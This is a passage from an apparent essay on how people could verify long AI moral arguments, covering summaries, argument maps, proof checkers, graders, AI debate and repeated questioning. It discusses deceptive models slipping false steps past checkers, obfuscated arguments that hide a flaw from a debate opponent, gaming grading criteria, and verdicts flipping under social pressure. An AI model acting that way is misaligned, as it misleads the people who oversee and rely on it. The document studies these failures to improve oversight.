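Palod and colleagues' results suggest that summaries are most useful to people who already know the subject. Readers who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged 79% of the answers correctly with a summary, about the same as those who saw only the answer. Readers who thought they might solve it given time judged 52% correctly with a summary and 62% with the full transcript. These groups were small, but the pattern is plausible because someone who knows the subject can fill in what a summary omits.

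An argument map keeps more of the structure. It is a diagram that places each claim under the conclusion it supports, usually with objections attached. A simple map for the asteroid reserve would look like this:

- **Hold a tenth of the newly reachable resources for later generations**
  - Some share should be held
    - People who live later count equally
    - A reserve would probably reach them
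    - People now would lose little by it
    - One ought to give a large benefit when the cost is small
  - The right share is a tenth
    - Estimates of future population, losses to theft, and so on

A delegate who doubts that a reserve would survive can see at once which conclusion depends on that claim. The map also clearly shows that the five-line version contains nothing that belongs under the second branch. With several thousand passages of calculation behind that branch, the map would save readers a lot of time.

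Turning a transcript into an argument map loses some information. A box that reads "people now would lose little by it" leaves out the doubts expressed in the original and the three earlier estimates that the model discarded. Whoever draws the map decides what counts as one claim and which objections to include, so a biased mapmaker could change the argument without misquoting a word. A map also shows how claims support one another but not which of them influenced the model, and its neat lines may encourage readers to confuse the two.

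The closest experimental evidence comes from Lim and colleagues, who compared six layouts, though not argument maps. The most popular layout, which gave a plan and then carried it out, was the favourite of 26% of participants, compared with 22% for a plain series of steps. But readers found only 57% of the planted errors with the plan, compared with 95.5% with plain steps. They also reported an error in 19% of the correct solutions, compared with 8%. No layout had more than 50 responses, so the difference in false alarms reflects only a few answers, and the texts were too short for a better structure to help much. The results still show that people can prefer a layout that makes them worse at finding mistakes.

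*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighting parts of a transcript helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive.

Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* preferred an overview from which they could open the details. An argument map whose boxes link to the original passages would fit that preference, and an auditor could use the links to check the map as well as the argument. If the map had 200 boxes, each linked to one 100-word passage, she could read all the passages in about an hour and a half and see whether the boxes were accurate.

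To look for omissions, she could read 300 random passages from the full record, which would take about two hours, and check where each belongs on the map. If a consideration missing from the map took up at least 1% of the record, she would have a 95% chance of finding it. She would probably still miss an objection that the model raised once and then dropped.

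## Arguments that people cannot check

A transcript can be complete, faithful and short enough to read, and still be too difficult for its readers to check. A delegate might read a 1,000-step argument about the asteroid reserve in an afternoon without being able to tell whether step 412 follows from step 411. Beginners in physics have the same trouble with research papers, but they can rely on physicists who understand the papers. If a model is capable enough, there may be nobody who can follow its argument.

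### How small errors add up

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all the steps are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the argument to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, the error rate could be no more than about one in 20,000 steps.

Ordinary review would not help much. If readers caught and fixed 30% of the errors, about the share of planted errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found, the chance of an error-free argument would rise only from 37% to 50%.

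These figures are somewhat pessimistic. Errors tend to cluster, because one false assumption can spoil fifty steps, so for a given average error rate, more arguments are free of errors than if errors were spread evenly. Some errors also don't affect the conclusion. But a model that is very reliable in short arguments can still be unreliable in long ones.

### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians have argued for half a century about proofs that nobody can check by hand, even though this problem should be easiest to deal with in mathematics, where people nearly always agree on whether a step in a proof follows. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof depended on thousands of computer calculations.

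The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and verify it. Accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, he argued, meant changing the concept of proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admired a genius called Simon so much that they came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. A person who accepts a step in an AI's moral argument because the model wrote it is relying on authority in much the same way.

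The Kepler conjecture caused more practical difficulties. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998 with a long text and a lot of computation. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees checked many individual claims and became strongly convinced that the approach was right, but they could not check everything. The full proof was not published until 2006, and even then the referees had not completely certified it.

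In 2003 Hales started a project to remove the remaining doubt with a formal proof. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines a formal proof as one in which every inference has been checked, back to the basic axioms of mathematics. The project took an international team more than a decade.

### How a proof checker earns trust

To use a proof checker, someone first has to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program, the kernel, then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. HOL Light, the main system used for the Kepler proof, has ten rules of inference and three axioms, and its kernel is only a few hundred lines long, which experts have examined closely. People who trust this small program can trust an enormous proof it has checked, regardless of who found the proof or why.

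Anyone with a computer can repeat the check. Checking the central part of the Kepler proof takes about five hours, but one supporting calculation, which covers nearly a thousand inequalities, takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. During the work, Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors and one more serious error in the technically hardest part of the original text.

Thomas Hales and his colleagues did not claim to have verified the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, because they had rewritten it to make it easier to formalise. The same caution would apply if an AI system translated its own transcript into a formal language, because the checker would verify only the translation.

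People also have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Hales and colleagues proved that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that a sphere of any radius r, as long as r is at least 1, contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the balls' centres. A reader has to see that this is Kepler's claim. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18, or about 0.74, plus c/r. As the sphere grows, c/r shrinks to nothing. A mathematician can work this out in a few minutes, whereas the referees could not finish checking the original proof in years.

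### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

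The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions releasing only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. That would be a poor record of a moral inquiry. For a theorem whose formal proof matches its paper, the lack of a fuller record does little to weaken the case, because even a deceptive model would have to get every false step past the proof checker.

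OpenAI had earlier announced solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that become infinite after a finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the ordinary written proof mostly incomprehensible, but they think there is little doubt that it is correct, because it came with a version in Lean, which a computer can check.

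Lean code can also give false reassurance. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for non-specialists, includes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, and only a reader who knows Lean would notice that it isn't Fermat's theorem.

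A formal proof can also be valid but prove less than its paper claims. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of the papers claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that the main result had been checked.

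Sometimes a theorem's statement alone is too long to check comfortably. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones. By far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. The proof assistant Lean also had a bug in 2026 that affected its guarantee against proving false statements, so its kernel, the part that checks proofs, deserves some scrutiny too.

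Many mathematicians want understanding from a proof more than certainty. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they see solving problems as a proxy for understanding, and they fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could harm that understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. He pointed out that no individual could fully absorb even the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

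Anthropic's Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code. Avigad and colleagues thought the code probably had little lasting value because nobody had seriously doubted the theorem. The international body, however, seriously doubts whether a tenth is right and has to decide, so a reliable check could help it even if the argument taught it nothing.

### A moral argument in a proof checker

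Philosophers and computer scientists have put moral arguments through proof checkers. The most ambitious example is probably the one in Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, who worked with an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth wanted to derive human rights from the bare fact that people act for purposes. His main steps, slightly simplified, are:

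1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them, meaning a right that others have a duty to respect.
6. So everyone who acts for purposes has the same right.

Gewirth calls the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency, and he thinks anyone who acts but rejects it contradicts themselves. Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades.

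Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to interpret Gewirth's argument before a computer could check it. Gewirth argues from the point of view of an "I", but standard logic has no such word. They therefore used a logic developed by the philosopher David Kaplan, in which the truth of a sentence can depend on who utters it. They took Gewirth's claim that every agent *must* accept the steps to mean that the steps are true whenever somebody utters them. "I am here now" is true in this way, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else.

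Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also needed a logic of obligation. Simple versions produce contradictions when someone breaks one duty and so acquires another, such as the duty to pay for a car she should not have dented. They chose a more complicated version that avoids this. They then confirmed, using a program that searches for counterexamples, that their combined logic did not imply that whatever happens ought to happen. If it had, it could have "proved" obligations that no sensible person would accept.

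With these choices and a few minor repairs to Gewirth's argument, the machine confirmed that the conclusion follows. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which summarises the work, notes that the steps in the formal proof correspond directly to Gewirth's own, and automated tools fill in the details. A philosopher can therefore see which step she disagrees with.

The result does not mean that people have the rights Gewirth described. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they aimed to assess the logic of his theory, not to defend it. Alasdair MacIntyre had objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something does not give a person a right to it. A proof checker cannot settle this objection, because it accepts the move from the fourth step to the fifth only if somebody has supplied a premise or definition that allows it, and MacIntyre can reject whatever they supplied.

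People can also dispute the translation. A defender of Gewirth might object that "true whenever somebody utters it" is weaker than what Gewirth meant by necessity, and no program can settle what he meant. The Fermat example shows that a small mistake can badly distort a statement, even in a subject where everyone agrees on what the words mean.

### Formalising the reserve argument

Suppose the international body asked the model to write its five steps for the asteroid reserve in a formal language. The checker would reject them, partly because the figure of a tenth appears in none of the premises. The steps also lack a premise that most readers would supply without noticing, which is that a reserve would do later generations much good. The second step is only that it would probably reach them.

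The model could repair the argument like this:

1. Gains to people who live later count as much as equal gains to people now.
2. A reserve of a tenth would probably benefit people who live later greatly.
3. A tenth is the largest share that people now could give up at little loss.
4. People ought to give the largest share they can at little loss, if the recipients would probably benefit greatly and their gains count equally.
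5. So people ought to hold back a tenth.

This version is valid, but the repair makes the fourth step much more demanding. The original step required people to give a large benefit when the sacrifice is small, while the new one requires them to keep giving until the sacrifice is no longer small. A delegate who accepted the original premise might well reject this one.

The new argument could also pass the checker but mislead people through a definition. Suppose the model defines "little loss" as an average loss of no more than 1% of income. A reserve could meet that definition if one person in twenty lost 15% of their income and everyone else lost about 0.25%. The proof would be valid, but the definition would hide the harm that delegates from poor countries care about most.

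A model whose only goal was to satisfy the checker could more crudely add the premise that people ought to hold back a tenth. An auditor should therefore read every premise and definition. This may be manageable even when the proof is very long. If 1,000 steps of reasoning rest on twelve premises, the delegates can argue about the premises and leave the steps to the machine.

Small chances of error in the premises can also add up. If each of the twelve had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. Checking the reasoning mechanically would not change this figure. The verdict might still be right for some other reason, but the delegates should not treat it as proved.

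A valid proof can also leave out an exception that people forgot, such as a third party's prior claim to the asteroid belt, and the checker cannot detect the omission.

Specialists formalised Gewirth's argument, which philosophers could already follow. Claude took only 11 days to write its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, so the work of translating a long moral argument is unlikely to remain an obstacle. The hard part will be agreeing on the premises and what they mean.

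### McGrath and the missing check

People who cannot judge the premises themselves need to know how often the model's moral judgements are right. In most fields, non-experts can find out whether an expert is reliable. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, anybody can count whether it rained on about 70 of them. *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* says we normally assume that others can check experts' claims against evidence and will become sceptical if the claims turn out to be false.

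McGrath argues that ethics has no such check. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) she presents the oddness of moral deference as a problem for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Davia and Palmira set out the puzzle in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* roughly as follows:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
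2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. Deferring to someone on a purely moral question does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

McGrath offers this as a puzzle for realists rather than a refutation. One possible solution is that moral experts exist but nobody can identify them, which would make the choice of expert suspect. She argued in 2008 that people cannot currently identify such experts. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes her as saying that there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right. McGrath added that careful study has not brought philosophers to agree. On her view, even a real moral expert would be in no position to know that she was one.

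This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on AI moral verdicts that people cannot check. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, distinguishes two conditions for moral expertise. An expert must have much more moral knowledge than most people, and others must have good reason to trust what she says. A model could meet only the first condition. It might be right about the reserve even though the delegates have no good reason to believe it.

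Cholbi also thinks that moral experts must know the correct moral theory and appeal to it in their advice. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, a moral expert has to be a utilitarian. This requirement would make experts even harder to recognise, because people would need to know which theory was correct before they could tell who the experts were.

Sherman thinks McGrath concedes too little. People can have good reason to distrust a moral opinion without being able to identify an expert. For example, many defenders of the slave trade profited from it, and people know from other subjects that money distorts judgement. McGrath accepted that abolitionists could reasonably have discounted their opponents' views for this reason. She also allowed that resting entirely on fallacious arguments counts against an opinion. But she doubted that one side of any current controversy is so clearly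 at fault.

Sherman's point means that an auditor can look for commercial pressure in a model's training, false factual premises and invalid steps, and can reject a model or a verdict when she finds them. But a model could pass all these tests and still have poor moral judgement, just as an honest and unbiased person can be bad at forecasting the weather.

### Other ways to test a moral adviser

The most obvious reply to McGrath is to build a track record on easy questions. Almost everybody agrees that slavery and torturing a child for fun are wrong. If a model correctly answered all 300 of a set of randomly chosen questions of this kind, its error rate on such questions would very probably be below 1%.

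But a model can learn the accepted answers from its training data, and nobody needs help with questions like these. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* also surveys evidence that human moral judgements are not perfectly reliable, so some of the accepted answers may be wrong. If 10% were wrong, a model that always answered correctly would score 90%, while one that copied people's opinions would score 100%. The test would favour the second model because of the questions people get wrong, which are where they most need a correct model.

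Researchers could reduce this problem by testing models on moral errors that people have since corrected. For example, they might train a model only on texts written before 1700 and ask it about slavery. If the model condemned slavery even though most of those texts accepted it, that would show it could do more than repeat the majority view. However, there are few such cases, and researchers would have to assume that present opinion about them is right.

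Later agreement could provide a slower test. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham argued in unpublished papers that the law should not punish sex between men. England and Wales did not even partly decriminalise it until 1967, and most people who read his argument now would say he was ahead of his time. Companies could record their models' controversial verdicts today, and publish a hash of the record to prove its date, so that later generations could see how many of the verdicts they share.

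The international body could hardly wait that long for its answer. The agreement would also have to be independent of the models. If people spent the next fifty years getting moral advice from the same systems, their eventual agreement might show only that the systems were persuasive. Large numbers of people have also agreed on terrible things. Sherman discusses the philosopher David Killoren's claim that, across history, most of the people one would have to regard as equally good judges have found slavery acceptable. Sherman doubts this, but even the possibility is a reason not to treat agreement as proof.

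Coherence is easier to test. An auditor could check whether a model applies the same principle to asteroids, fish stocks and pensions, and whether its verdicts conflict with one another or with judgements that people are very sure of. A proof checker could confirm that a set of principles leads to a contradiction, even if the proof takes thousands of steps. This would prove that at least one of the principles was false.

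A model that passes a consistency test may still be badly wrong. Killoren argues that slaveholders could have made their views logically consistent, and Sherman agrees that most such positions could probably be made consistent, though they would be less elegant. A company could also train a model to defend the same bad principle in every case.

The remaining reply is to practise on questions that people can still judge. Philosophers could study a few hundred of the model's shorter arguments in depth, on subjects they know well, and record how often they find a mistake. Including arguments for unwelcome conclusions would make it harder for the model to do well by telling people what they already believe. This would not provide the uncontroversial check that McGrath asked for, because the philosophers would be using their own moral judgement. But they would judge after seeing the reasons, and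 readers could compare the assessments of philosophers who disagree about moral theory.

A good record on short arguments does not guarantee a good record on long ones. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, the philosophers would expect to find no mistakes in about 95% of the model's 50-step arguments, since 0.999⁵⁰ is about 0.95, but only 37% of its 1,000-step arguments would be free of mistakes. The philosophers would need to test arguments of increasing length and see how quickly the record worsened. For arguments too long to check, they would need some way to break them into parts small enough to judge, for example by having AI systems debate an argument until they disagreed about only a single step.

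## Checking by other AI systems and by repetition

AI systems can read in minutes what would take a person months, so an auditor can have other models check a long moral argument. These models can grade the reasoning or debate it before a judge. The auditor can also ignore the transcript and ask the question again in different ways to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Grading the reasoning

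*MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral scenarios with criteria for grading how a model reasons about them. Some scenarios concern advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness, and others concern AI agents acting on their own. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario, and a second specialist reviewed each scenario's list. Each criterion names one thing that good reasoning would include or avoid, and has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A language model then decides which criteria a transcript meets.

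Roughly, the score is the share of the total weight that the transcript gets right. With four invented criteria for the asteroid question, it would work like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the transcript do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers what poor countries would lose | +3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Estimates the chance that a reserve survives | +2 | No | 0 of 2 |
| States how certain the verdict is | +1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
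| Treats the chairman's opinion as a reason | −3 | No | 3 of 3 |

This transcript gets 7 of 9 points, or 78%.

The project graded 14 reasoning models on 500 of the scenarios. On average, their transcripts met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying the relevant considerations, and only 48% of those about weighing them against one another. A model's results on mathematics and coding tests barely predicted its grade.

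The grades partly depend on how much of the reasoning the grader could see. For closed models, the grader generally had only a summary. The eight closed models averaged 42% on weighing considerations and the six open-weight models averaged 55%, but the summaries may have left the weighing out. In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one. *MoReBench* suggests that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

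The project also tested whether the criteria favoured particular verdicts. For 30 scenarios, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets got average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. A fair grader should score both sides about equally, but this also means that a high grade is not evidence for a verdict over its opposite. One model could recommend a reserve of a tenth and another no reserve, and both could get excellent marks.

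A rationalisation can also get the same grade as a faithful transcript, since the grader has only the text to judge. If developers train models on criteria like these, a model might learn to mention poor countries in every answer about resources, whether or not those countries' losses affect its recommendations.

### Facts that nobody points out

Most tests of moral reasoning describe each case in a short passage that contains little besides the morally important facts, so the model doesn't have to find those facts itself. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations and found only one that gave models raw information and left them to pick out what mattered. Only three tested whether a model notices that it needs to know more.

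*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Six models and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 published moral cases. They had to identify the relevant facts, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and list anything else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and each model did better on at least one.

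The researchers then prepared 12 new cases, which had no morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at picking out the relevant facts in these cases. All six still did about as well as lay people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions from the facts they had picked.

The gap was real but modest. Based on the estimated score of the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raters would prefer its choice of relevant facts to a lay person's about 41% of the time. The researchers had also selected the most thoughtful of several lay answers for each case. All six models are now old. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people, though that may be because lay people did the rating.

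The asteroid question would resemble the second experiment more than the first. The model would have to find the relevant facts itself, and it might never look up an old treaty that gives somebody a claim to the belt. A grader who reads only the transcript cannot see that the treaty is missing. A list of criteria would reveal the omission only if its author had thought of the treaty, and the author may know no more than the model about a new question.

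### How a debate works

An opponent has a better chance than a grader of finding what a transcript left out, because it can go looking for objections. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems should argue in front of a judge who is weaker than either of them. In the version that breaks up long arguments, a debate goes as follows:

1. Model A gives an answer, and model B disputes it.
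2. A supports its answer with several smaller claims.
3. B picks the claim it thinks is false.
4. A supports that claim with still smaller ones, and B picks again.
5. When they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check, the judge decides it, and the winner of that point wins the debate.

Suppose A claims that people alive now would lose little from a reserve. B disputes this, so A estimates the loss for each country. B picks a poor country, where A's estimate is 0.5% of income. A supports the figure with a forecast of the country's mining revenue, and B replies that the forecast uses the wrong population. The judge can look up the population without reading the rest of the argument.

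The method relies on lies being easier to refute than to defend. If A knows that B will find any weak point, A's best strategy is to give an answer without one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, in an idealised version, a judge with limited abilities can settle problems far too complex for the judge to solve alone. Their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so B could always find a false claim if there was one.

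### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. It can break a false claim into pieces so difficult that an honest opponent knows one is false but cannot tell which. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a thousand-digit number is not prime, but finding any of its factors may take far too long. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and assert that each range contains none. If just one range contains a factor, an honest opponent who has to pick a range blindly has a 0.1% chance of picking it.

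Moral arguments can be obfuscated in a similar way. A model could support the claim that a reserve would greatly benefit later generations with 300 smaller claims about population, law, storage and prices. Its opponent might know that most reserves meant to last for centuries have failed, but be unable to say which of the 300 claims is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that obfuscation arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

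In their solution, one model, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but its opponent, the estimator, now only gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the two models repeat the process for that claim. If neither can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

In the example with the large number, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover cannot show that any single figure is unreasonable, but together the figures leave serious doubt about whether all 1,000 ranges contain no factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

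The estimator can use the same tactic against a true argument, so an honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. If an argument needs all of twelve independent premises, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 54%. If the estimator lowers each figure to 93%, that chance falls to 42%. If the argument needed only any seven of the twelve, the chance that enough were true would be above 99.9% in both cases. The precise definition of stability has been hard to get right, and three of the authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

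The argument for the asteroid reserve depends on every one of its steps, so this kind of debate might reject it even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe such rejections as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense for software, which a company can decline to use. Rejecting the reserve would not be safe in the same way, because it would leave people today free to use up the whole belt.

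The theory also assumes that human judgement is correct on the smallest questions, where the debate ends. This is reasonable if the last question is about a country's population. But if it is whether people born later count equally, the theory still treats the judge's answer as the truth, even though the delegates may disagree about that very question.

### Debate experiments

Researchers usually test debate on questions with known answers so they can tell whether the judge was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses only such questions. It notes that debate has helped in experiments where the debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge, but that the gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change that divide the public, but these are still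 matters of fact.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied whether debate can overcome what a judge already believes. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not improve.

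Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so debate took these judges from somewhat worse than guessing to slightly better. When several people's weighted votes were combined, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

An earlier study by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the asteroid question. In it, four models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, in front of a weaker model. Before the debates, the researchers recorded which side each debater favoured.

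Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured, and the researchers take this as evidence that lies are hard to defend. But the judge may have favoured the same side as the debaters. It chose the same answer in about 85% of the repeated debates on a question, even though the debaters and their arguments varied. The researchers think the judge's existing opinions played a substantial part. It may also be that one side usually had the better case, and without an answer key nobody can tell which explanation is right.

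Some of the results are worrying under either explanation. When the debaters took turns, the judge tended to favour whichever spoke second. Models that could choose their side often argued against their earlier view if their input indicated that the judge was likely to disagree with it. When another model compared individual arguments with the writers' identities hidden, it rated arguments against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. How well a model argues for a side is therefore a poor guide to which side it would take if asked.

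### What a debate can settle without an answer key

A debate about a moral question can still settle many of the points the verdict depends on. If B shows that A used the wrong population, contradicted itself or overlooked a treaty, the judge can confirm this without having a view on the ethics of reserves. Unlike a summary or a grader, a debate also gives B a reason to raise objections that A has an incentive to leave out.

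Some disputes will end in disagreement over a moral premise, even if both sides agree on every figure. A might say that a tenth is a small loss because it costs the average person less than 1% of income, and B might reply that nobody should judge a loss by the average when some people would lose 15%. A judge who declared a winner at that point would only reveal which premise they prefer.

The international body could instead ask the debaters to keep debating until they settle the facts, then list the moral premises on which they still disagree. The delegates would vote on those premises. To test how much the choice of judge affects the outcome, the body could show the same debate to judges who start with opposite views. If most of them end up agreeing, the arguments probably changed some judges' minds, though perhaps by exploiting a weakness that the judges share. If each judge keeps their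 original view, the outcome depends on who picks the judge.

### Asking the question again

Repeating an inquiry under different conditions is the closest equivalent to replication for a moral verdict. It can reveal that the verdict depends on something that ought to be irrelevant, though it cannot show that the verdict is true.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four ordinary chatbots decide who was to blame in 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. They retold each story in eleven ways and, for a smaller sample, also changed the instructions.

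| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None; the same request again | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail added, removed or altered | 7.5% |
| A remark that suggests who is to blame | 10.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| The story retold from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| No set list of verdicts to choose from | 55.0% |

Changing trivial details altered the verdicts no more than chance would. But in 38% of all the disputes, the verdict stayed the same after these small edits and changed when the point of view did. An auditor who tried only small edits would therefore overestimate how stable the verdicts were. The last figure in the table partly reflects cases where the models gave advice without blaming anyone.

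In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question, about whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and left his behaviour towards his girlfriend unchanged. All three switched to blaming him.

Verdicts that blamed nobody changed most often, 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. Reasoning models were not much more consistent, with 19.4% of their verdicts changing across the changes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried on them. Madur found that verdicts rarely change when reasoning is switched off, but that result came mostly from scenarios on which models agree, so it is weak evidence that verdicts are stable in close cases.

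Social pressure can change a model's verdict without any new argument. Kim and Flanigan told each of nine models that experts or a majority favoured the answer it had not given. When the pressure was strongly worded, the models switched on about 37% of moral questions, whether the benchmark counted the new answer as right or wrong. On factual questions, they switched to right answers 40% of the time and to wrong ones 32%.

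The results cannot establish the researchers' conclusion that models are unable to tell good moral pressure from bad, because the models matched the experiment's moral labels no better than chance even without pressure. The switching rates are still informative, because the models received no reason to change their answers. The rates ranged from 10–16% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to more than 60% for GPT-4o-mini.

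### Changes that ought to matter

A verdict that never changed would also be a bad sign. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule to prevent harm, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims relatives instead of strangers. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

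In a survey of 132 people, answers also shifted, most when the victims were relatives (about 12 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (about 8 points). Most models responded most strongly to the benefits.

It is unclear which of these shifts are mistakes. Spelling out a benefit that was already clear from the story adds no information, so it probably shouldn't change the verdict. Replacing a stranger with a daughter changes the facts, and moral philosophers disagree about how much that should matter. An auditor who treated every shift as an error would be assuming an impartial moral theory.

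Before running a test, the auditor therefore has to decide which changes should affect the verdict, and this requires moral judgement. For the asteroid question, most delegates could agree that the order of the paragraphs should not matter and that the likely survival of the reserve should matter a lot. They might disagree about whether it should matter that the later people are their own descendants.

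### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Asking several models the same question seems similar to having several laboratories run the same experiment. Suppose five models each answer 80% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. All five would be right about 33% of the time and all wrong about 0.03% of the time, so a unanimous answer would be right in 99.9% of cases.

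Now suppose that all five models get 15% of the questions wrong because they learned the same mistake from the same texts. On the other questions each is right 94% of the time, independently, so each model's overall accuracy is still 80%. All five would be right on about 63% of the questions and wrong on 15%. A unanimous verdict would be right in only 81% of cases, hardly better than a single model's. Adding more models that had learned the same mistake could not help with the questions they all get wrong.

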